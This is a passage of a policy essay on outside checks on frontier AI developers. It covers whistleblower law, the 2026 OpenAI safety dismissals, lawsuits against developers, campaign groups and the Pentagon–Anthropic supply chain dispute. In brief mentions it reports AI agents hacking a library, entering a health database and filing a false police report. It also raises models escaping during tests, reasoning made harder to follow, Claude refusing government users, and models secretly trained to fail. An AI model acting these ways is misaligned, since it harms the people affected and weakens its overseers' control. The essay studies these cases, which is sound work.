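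The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is wider. Senator Chuck Grassley and members of both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, protect reports of serious dangers as well as violations, and stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. A dismissed worker could win reinstatement and double back pay, but again no reward. The bill went to committee in the Senate and had a companion in the House, but neither chamber passed it that year. In October 2026, the twenty Democrats who wrote to OpenAI asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, which suggests that federal law did not already guarantee this protection.

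### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face incident. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped run the programme that sets out the evidence for a model's safety.

In September, The Information described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, and OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, the company's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of them had been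 exchanging disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and OpenAI suspected them of passing him details of its model designs.

OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with METR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not said what the violations were.

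The three deny leaking anything. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he replied, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it gave her a different reason, that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had received access to the inbox for recruiting work and had asked IT to remove that access.

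Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI had good reason to worry about secrets, since the dismissals also followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages could be a way to hide a leak or just a sensible habit among people who work on security. But when a company declines to give its reasons in writing, it is hard to rule out a pretext. OpenAI could show its evidence to the Foundation's safety and security committee, which could judge it without publishing trade secrets. The three addressed their letter of protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to that committee, among other bodies.

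In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Employees could be left guessing even if OpenAI is right about all three. An engineer worried about the next model would know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outside researchers, but not what they did wrong. SB 53 would not reassure her much, because METR and Greenblatt are not among those it lets employees report to. The case also resembles OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

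Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly overstated, because someone told The New York Times that OpenAI's executives had disregarded warnings from two employees. But the public learned of the warnings only after the breach.

### Resignation, and the shares that make it expensive

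Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. The Associated Press reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that more than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace and promised to let in outside evaluators. Coxon probably added to the pressure on them, but so did the Hugging Face breach and a petition for a slowdown that over a thousand AI company employees had signed in July.

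Coxon told Mills (2026), for the Axios article *Scoop*, that he feared a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners, but that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He did not accuse it of breaking a law or a promise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger kept working there. Anthropic therefore seems to tolerate at least this kind of criticism, though a general warning is easier to tolerate than proof of a particular failure.

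A resignation can attract attention, but the company loses someone who might have noticed the next problem, and the tenth resignation will make less news than the first. Resigning can also be very expensive for the employee. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received his first shares. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Mills points out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares already.

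Employees who stay have the same conflict of interest. If an engineer holds shares worth $5 million and her report cuts the company's value by 10%, she loses $500,000 even if nobody finds out who sent it. Laws against retaliation don't cover that loss. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that American companies gave ordinary staff more stock options while they were misstating their accounts. Among those companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegations. The options seem to have discouraged reporting, though the companies may not have intended this.

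Employees' shares, like Amazon's stake in Anthropic, give their holders a reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the company, but not to object to a profitable release that endangers strangers. They also help explain why most of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023. A stock market listing may make employees less financially dependent on the company, because they can sell their shares and invest the money elsewhere. Until then, a company that wants honest warnings could at least promise that nobody will lose earned shares for criticising it.

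### When the dangerous thing is legal

Reward schemes pay a share of a penalty, so they pay nothing when the company has broken no law. Coxon could not have earned a reward for his warning. An engineer who knows that her employer is about to train a model it does not understand could not earn one either, unless a law forbids the training.

Existing law does cover some deception about safety, however, because companies may not mislead the government or their investors. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act that it had sold federal agencies equipment with software vulnerabilities. The government did not need to show that a hacker had exploited any of them. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. An AI developer that sold a model to a federal agency and lied about having tested it could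 face a similar suit. If a developer sells shares to the public, an employee who could prove that it had misled investors about an important safety practice might also earn a reward from the SEC.

In both cases the offence is lying, so a company that admits it did no tests, or never promises any, has less to fear than one that breaks a careful promise. Rewards for exposing broken promises could therefore lead developers to promise less, unless a law specifies what they must do.

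### Fewer people to say no

An employee can also refuse to do the work, but this restrains a company only if it needs that employee. Suppose 100 people work on a dangerous project and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. If AI systems take over most of the work and only ten people remain, the chance falls to 18%.

The remaining ten may also know less. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that agents can go on carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on, so there may be no one who could object when a decision is made. Automation weakens other kinds of counterpower too, but it affects employees first because their power comes from their labour. A reward can partly make up for this by giving those who remain a stronger reason to speak up, if they can still understand what the agents are doing.

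### Could a reward scheme work for AI safety?

Whistleblowing could work for violations that leave records. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee can often prove that a company skipped a test it had promised or hid an incident, and a court does not need to decide how dangerous the model was.

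The penalties are too small, though. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000. The engineer at the start of this section risked losing $1 million, so reporting openly would be a bad bargain for her even if she were very likely to win. A fine of 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be about $680 million, and a 10% share would be $68 million. That is enough to outweigh the loss of a career and a large shareholding, and may be more than enough, but a legislature could cap the reward. Anthropic itself has proposed penalties linked to worldwide revenue.

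The legal duty would have to be specific. A ban on building "unsafe AI" would invite the speculative claims that critics fear, because employees and courts would disagree about what it meant. A better law would require a developer to run certain tests before it trains or uses a model above a set level of capability, keep the results, report incidents within a fixed time, and tell its auditors the truth. It would cover models used only inside the company. The law or an independent body would have to set the tests, because a company that set its own could avoid paying rewards by making the tests easy.

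Evidence about a frontier model may include secrets that a foreign government would want, so whistleblowers need a secure way to report it. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. An AI whistleblower scheme could pay only people who use such a channel to reach technically competent officials. This would also address part of OpenAI's concern about leaks to outside researchers. To protect internal reporting, the scheme could copy the SEC's 120-day rule.

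Delays are harder to fix, because whistleblower cases often take years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. An official who receives a credible report would need the power to order an immediate inspection and, if necessary, halt the work while the case goes on. The state could pay a modest fixed sum once inspectors confirm the report, and the larger share after it collects the fine.

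None of this would help an employee who thinks a lawful release is too dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record every serious objection before the decision, along with the name of whoever overruled it. The objector's name would be visible to an outside supervisor but not to the public. They want at least some of the objectors to be people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the release. Their model is the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker can pull to stop production without fear of punishment. At Toyota, though, a stop delays production by only a few minutes, and a manager who fears losing a race will find a stop of several months much harder to forgive.

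## Lawsuits and organised opponents

Authors, bereaved families, rivals and campaign groups can oppose a developer openly because they have no job there to lose. If they sue, a court can make the developer pay damages, hand over internal documents or stop what it is doing. Such opponents usually look for evidence on one side only, but economists have found reasons to doubt that a neutral official would investigate better.

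### Why partisans may look harder

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, study a decision-maker who pays others to gather evidence. The decision-maker cannot see how hard they look, so has to base their pay on the decision that results. Suppose an official is deciding whether to tighten a safety rule, loosen it or leave it alone. One investigation might prove that the rule misses a danger, and another might prove that it blocks something useful. Each costs 1 and has a 40% chance of success. If both succeed, or neither does, the official leaves the rule alone.

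A neutral investigator who is paid the same whatever happens has no reason to carry out either investigation. If he gets a bonus whenever the rule changes, one investigation gives him a 40% chance of earning it. Doing both raises the chance only to 48%, because the findings cancel out if both succeed. The bonus would have to be 12.5 to make the second investigation worthwhile, and he would then earn 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each investigation had a 50% chance of success, no bonus would be big enough, because the second investigation would not raise his chance of earning it.

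The official could instead hire two advocates, and pay one only if the rule gets stricter and the other only if it gets looser. Each earns his bonus when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, which happens 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 covers his cost. The official pays 2 on average for both investigations, a third of what a neutral investigator would charge. An advocate will hide evidence that hurts his own side, but his opponent is looking for it. A neutral investigator who finds evidence on both sides also has a reason to hide one side's, because he earns the bonus if the rule changes, and nobody else is looking for the evidence he hides.

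*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that extends the model, finds that people who already favour one side cost less to hire than impartial ones. That fits campaign groups, whose staff often accept lower pay than a company's lawyers because they believe in the cause.

But opponents who investigate the same question may both search less, according to *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics. The groups in the paper's model can hide evidence but cannot forge it, so an official draws conclusions from their silence. Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model is dangerous, and that a safety group has a 60% chance of finding proof if it is. If the group alone investigates and reports nothing, the official lowers the estimate to about 29%. Now suppose the developer is also investigating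 and has a 60% chance of finding proof of safety if the AI model is safe. If neither reports anything, the estimate stays at 50%. The safety group then has less reason to search, because proof would leave the estimate 50 points higher than silence would, instead of 71. Groups on the same side also search less, because each hopes the other will do the work.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates look for different things, one for dangers and the other for costs, while the Toulouse paper's warning is about opponents who duplicate each other's search. Lefebvre and Martimort find that groups tend to divide the questions among themselves, and that the decision-maker does best when each group takes the questions likely to favour its own side. An official could therefore ask safety groups about a model's dangers and the developer about its benefits,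 and treat silence from either as suspicious.

This works in their model when the questions matter about equally and the official knows how well each group can search. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. Whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe matters more than most other questions, and the developer holds most of the evidence. An official can learn almost nothing from the silence of a nonprofit that has never had access to the system.

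### A third party at the table

A regulator and a company that deal with each other for years learn to cooperate, which saves both of them trouble. But their familiarity also makes it easier for the company to win the regulator over. Moving officials around or limiting their discretion makes such capture harder, but it also damages the cooperation. In *Tripartism*, an article from the early 1990s, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a public interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the company, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company.

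Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 to a company and winning over the regulator costs 6, so the company comes out 4 ahead. If it also has to win over a public interest group at the same price, it loses 2 and has no reason to try. In AI, such a group could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and could sue if officials ignored it. Its staff would face penalties for leaking the company's secrets.

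The group then needs a check of its own, because it might take the company's money or be so hostile that it obstructs harmless products. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition from other groups, which can challenge the incumbent for its place. If several groups can each sue on their own, the company has to win over all of them, but if they must agree before suing, it needs only one, just as Roman nobles could block the tribunes by winning over one of them. Separate rights to sue also let the most hostile group take the company to court whenever it likes, so judges would have to dismiss weak cases quickly.

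*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that Ayres and Braithwaite give too little weight to the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. This is a strong objection, because if officials choose which group gets the seat, a group that wants to keep it has a reason to please them. Letting the affected people elect their representative, as workers in some countries elect safety representatives, would reduce this problem, but few people would closely follow an election about AI evaluations.

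### Small losses and large gains

Groups like these have trouble forming. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a product earns a company $10 million and costs a million people $20 each. They lose twice as much as the company gains, and a campaign costing $1 million would stop it. But each person would gain at most $20 from the campaign, whether or not she contributed. The company has good reason to spend even $5 million to protect its $10 million.

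*When Olson Meets Dahl* traces the problem to private information. If everyone knew how much each member cared, a group could share the cost and organise efficiently. Because only each member knows how much they care, they can claim to care very little and leave the others to pay, which weakens the group's influence. Groups of companies have fewer members to coordinate and more at stake. The legal scholar Matthew Wansley writes in *Virtuous Capture* that the most important of the rich, concentrated groups that lobby year after year are associations of businesses.

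A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, partly solves the problem of organising many people with small claims. If a million people have a joint claim for $20 million and their lawyer can expect a quarter of it, the lawyer stands to earn $5 million and will do the organising for them.

Courts can also make joint action harder. Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge required a group of writers, including the journalist John Carreyrou, to bring separate lawsuits against six AI companies. Separate cases cost the writers more, while each company still pays for its own defence.

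### Who has sued the developers

The main AI cases differ in what the plaintiffs want and what they can threaten.

| Plaintiff | Stake | Lever | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Payment for their books | Large damages for each pirated book | Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion; the ruling that allows training still stands |
| Families of users who died | Compensation, and preventing other deaths | Damages and bad publicity | Some confidential settlements, more protection for teenagers; other cases continue |
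| Elon Musk | Money, and a rival company | Damages and the release of internal documents | A jury rejected the case in May 2026 as too late |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Their mission, and staff time | A court order to stop | No ruling by 13 November 2026 |

The authors had the most leverage, because American copyright law sets damages of up to $150,000 for each registered work that someone deliberately copies, and the owner does not have to prove any loss. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books, but that it had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated ones in a "central library". Anthropic settled before a trial that could have cost it hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

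Anthropic's settlement over pirated books covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, and owners have claimed 91% of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). Few authors would have hired a lawyer to recover $3,000, but the lawyers who represented all of them received more than $101 million. They had requested $187.5 million, which the judge reduced before giving final approval in July 2026.

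The total is about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, though it was a much heavier burden when the company agreed to it. The case gave developers a strong reason to stop using pirate libraries but not to stop training on books, because a developer that buys its copies can rely on the part of Alsup's ruling that allowed such training.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, in 2024 after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the chatbot's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. That November, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company introduced parental controls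 the next month. The lawsuits probably hastened both changes, but journalists and members of Congress were also pressing for them. A more recent case, Turner-Scott v. OpenAI, also names Sam Altman as a defendant and was active in San Francisco in May 2026, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, a group that supports such suits.

Musk is a different kind of opponent because he has plenty of money and a competing company. He helped found OpenAI as a charity and later sued it and Microsoft for more than $130 billion, ArcaMax reported. The law professor Dana Brakman Reiser told Fortune (2024) that normally only a charity's directors or an attorney general can sue to enforce its mission, because otherwise anyone who cared about a charity could take its directors to court. Musk argued that OpenAI had deceived him personally by taking his donations and then abandoning its purpose. OpenAI (2025)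 accused him in a counterclaim of making a fake takeover bid to disrupt its future.

Even a selfish plaintiff can produce useful evidence, and OpenAI may well have been right that Musk was one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in the case that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, addressed to the independent directors, before they dismissed Altman in 2023. Journalists had already reported that Sutskever sent the directors documents of this kind, but he had to confirm it under oath because of the lawsuit. Musk lost because the jury decided he had waited too long to sue.

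### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court. The groups want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on a state law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property.

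Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* draws heavily on the companies' own words. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and a passage Anthropic had added to its share prospectus that same week, warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Disclosures meant to protect Anthropic from its shareholders have therefore given other opponents material to use against it. The complaint also lists incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

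Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property. The four groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy, so the groups may meet this requirement.

Persuading a judge to halt an industry will be much harder. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. They include building superintelligence, which no statute mentions, and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. A court seems far more likely to prohibit the hacking, since hacking is already a crime and a court can tell whether it has happened.

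State governments are also using lawsuits over injuries that a court can easily recognise to seek limits on future AI models, whose dangers have not yet killed anyone. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight more states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves. They also want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

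After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company was already under pressure over the Hugging Face breach, so the lawsuit may have contributed little to the pause. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November.

Lawsuits can also push developers the other way. In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, alleging that their agreement to slow down illegally restrains competition (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). Musk's AI company is itself suing to overturn a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The outcome may depend on how strictly the appeal judges apply the constitutional right to free speech, and a strict approach could endanger other disclosure laws (Transformer's *The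 lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit arguing against the company in that case, also represents the groups in the November suit.

### Harms without a plaintiff

An author whose book was copied or a family that lost a relative can point to a specific loss. Copyright owners are especially well placed to sue, because the law already treats what they lost as property. In October 2026 the owners of rights in 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic for nearly $50 million, or about $180,000 a song. Most of these plaintiffs never bought anything from the company they sued, so lawsuits can protect third parties where market pressure does not.

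Suppose a developer releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected death toll is 1,000, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies and no family has a claim. American courts rarely award damages to people who have only been put at risk, and people not yet born cannot sue. If a model escapes during a test and does no measurable damage, nobody has much to sue for, even if the next escape could be disastrous.

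The possible victims of a catastrophe together have an enormous stake in preventing it, but whoever sues must pay for a lawsuit that protects everyone. This is Olson's collective action problem on a very large scale. Nonprofits such as Public Citizen try to solve it by using donations to fund lawsuits. In fraud cases, the government solves a similar problem by paying private people who sue a share of the money they recover, but a suit to prevent a disaster recovers no money to share.

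### Suing after the fact

A settlement can be good for the plaintiff and bad for other people with claims against the same company. Suppose a family has a 50% chance of winning 10 in court, so its claim is worth 5. A trial would also release documents that lead other families to bring claims costing the company 30. The company therefore expects to lose 35 at trial and will gladly pay 12 for a settlement that keeps the documents secret. The family reasonably accepts, since 12 is more than twice what it could expect from a jury, but the other families never see the evidence.

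Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms. By then a judge had publicly ruled on some of the legal questions, but no jury had decided whether a chatbot's maker was responsible for a death. A Florida law makes agreements to conceal a public hazard unenforceable, and other states could copy it. A suit for a court order, like the one in November, is also harder to end with a payment, because the plaintiffs have not asked for damages.

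Even an honest and determined plaintiff can lose because causation is hard to prove. Suppose two people in some group would have died anyway, and a product raises the number to three. The product is responsible for a third of the deaths, but each family can show only a 33% chance that it killed their relative. Civil courts generally require more than 50%, so the company would pay nothing. Families suing over a chatbot can use chat logs to show exactly what it wrote. Victims of a biological attack would find causation harder to prove if the attacker had used three different AI models and a textbook.

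Courts are also slow. Authors sued Anthropic over copyright in 2024, and the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected in the last week of November 2026, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website. The American government's competition case against Meta took five years. By then the market had changed so much that the judge's reasoning led many to conclude that such litigation cannot keep pace with technology, Tech Policy Press (2025) reports.

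The threat of damages fails if a disaster is large enough, because the developer would be unable to pay them and money could not compensate people who had died. A court can prevent such harm only by acting beforehand, when the evidence is weakest and a mistaken order to stop would be most expensive.

### Campaign groups' money and access

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, call citizens' groups a necessary counterpower in AI governance. Governments want AI investment, so each hesitates to regulate while others aren't regulating. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro argue that bringing in new players can break this deadlock. New players can do so if they change what the existing ones stand to gain or lose.

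Their historical example supports this condition. In 1789 the Third Estate represented at least 97% of the French population, but it had only one vote in the Estates General, the same as the clergy and the nobility each had, and its seat did it little good. Its position improved when it declared itself the National Assembly and announced that taxes would be lawful only while it continued to meet. The king was nearly bankrupt at the time.

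Campaign groups have no taxes to withhold and little money. Ibison reports that the European AI and Society Fund supports more than 40 organisations with over €8 million, about €200,000 each. A coalition of American charities promised more than $200 million for public-interest AI work in 2023. Public Citizen, which is not a neutral source, put Big Tech's political spending at $1.1 billion in November 2025. These figures cover different places and purposes, but the difference in scale is real. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro themselves say that civil society needs lasting funds to stay independent.

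Access to information is at least as serious a problem. Participants in the workshop that Ibison describes said that companies control what outsiders learn about AI and use non-disclosure agreements to keep sources quiet. A lawsuit can force a company to release documents, but only if the case survives long enough. Companies can also use lawsuits to demand records from their critics. During the Musk case, OpenAI demanded records from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including information about their funders, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. A company can treat such demands as a routine legal expense, but they can take up weeks for a group with a handful of staff.

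Small groups have still won some large fights. Ibison's participants pointed to Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, for which children's charities, bereaved families and fraud victims campaigned together. The campaign succeeded partly because it had one simple demand, that online platforms should owe their users a duty of care. In 2024 the participants could not name an equivalent demand for AI. A coalition that includes authors who want to be paid and parents who want safer chatbots may not agree on a demand as simple as "stop".

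Campaign groups have the most influence when they bring evidence to someone with more power to act. After Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI cited the case in a letter asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate, ArcaMax reported. Bonta can sue over OpenAI's charitable mission, which the coalition probably could not have done itself.

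## Governments and developers as checks on each other

The California attorney general, who could sue OpenAI, works for a state that depends heavily on taxes from AI companies' employees and shareholders. Most governments have a similar conflict of interest. They buy AI, tax it, use it to compete with one another and fear it, and each interest gives them reasons both to restrain developers and to be lenient with them.

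| A government's interest | Why it might restrain a developer | Why it might go easy |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | It wants models that reliably do what its officials ask | It wants the best model, and few companies sell one |
| Taxing AI | A disaster would cost it revenue and emergency spending | Data centres and well-paid engineers could move elsewhere |
| Competing with other states | A careless developer may let a rival steal its models | A cautious developer may fall behind the rival's |
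| Keeping power | A company could become too strong to govern | The company's AI can make officials stronger |

A government can also use its power over a developer to remove a precaution, as the US defence department tried to do in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways it forbade to ordinary customers, including for offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do, according to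 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

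On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

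Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that it said included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". The formal supply chain risk designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. No American company had received one before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said the two sides were "very close".

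The Pentagon had relied on two laws that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. It won one and lost the other.

| | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk the law covers** | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
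| **Ruling** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one, 25 September 2026 |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| **Next step** | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, although the Pentagon had said the company might disable Claude during a war. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also noted that officials were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, while calling the company a threat. She accepted that the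 Pentagon could choose another supplier.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot use old versions forever. Katsas added that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January, which made officials wonder whether Claude would work when they needed it. (Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to that use.)

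Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Congress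 could also change the law. A defence bill under discussion in July would forbid officials to designate a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's refusal probably did little to restrain the Pentagon. By September the department was about to move all its classified AI work to other companies' models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But the Pentagon could do Anthropic a lot of damage. A company that turns down a customer normally loses only that customer's business, which in this case was worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon also put pressure on its contractors, and Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result, a risk that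 other suppliers will have noticed.

### Should a company be able to restrain a state?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. His language was intemperate, but the accusation has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If one AI company is allowed to decide which lawful policies its government can carry out, so is a company with worse values. That company might refuse to let tax inspectors use its model to examine its accounts, or help only the politicians it favours.

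A military also has to know that its equipment will work. A rifle fires even if its manufacturer dislikes the war, but an AI model can refuse, and its maker might have trained it to refuse in ways that nobody else has noticed. Lawfare describes the government's concern that undisclosed guardrails, reflecting a company's private view of morality, could endanger soldiers and civilians.

Anthropic's lawyer answered at the May hearing that the government can choose not to buy Claude if the model does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company has an ordinary commercial right to decline to sell something for a particular use, and the maker of a new technology may know better than its customers where it fails.

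The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it seems, because the executive branch initially decides what the law allows it to do, and courts may never hear about a secret programme. Until now, a government that wanted to watch its whole population needed thousands of people to read the files, and some of them might have refused or told a newspaper. If AI does the reading, the company that supplies it may be one of the few parties left that can object. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, even though their employers stood to gain its business.

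Montesquieu distinguished the power to reject from the power to resolve. A company that openly refuses a use before it signs a contract is only rejecting, and the government can look for another supplier. If the company secretly trained its model to fail in a war it disapproved of, it would be making military policy. On the evidence Lin reviewed, Anthropic had refused openly before signing. It seems right to protect open refusals and forbid hidden controls, which the military can guard against by testing each version before using it, as it already does.

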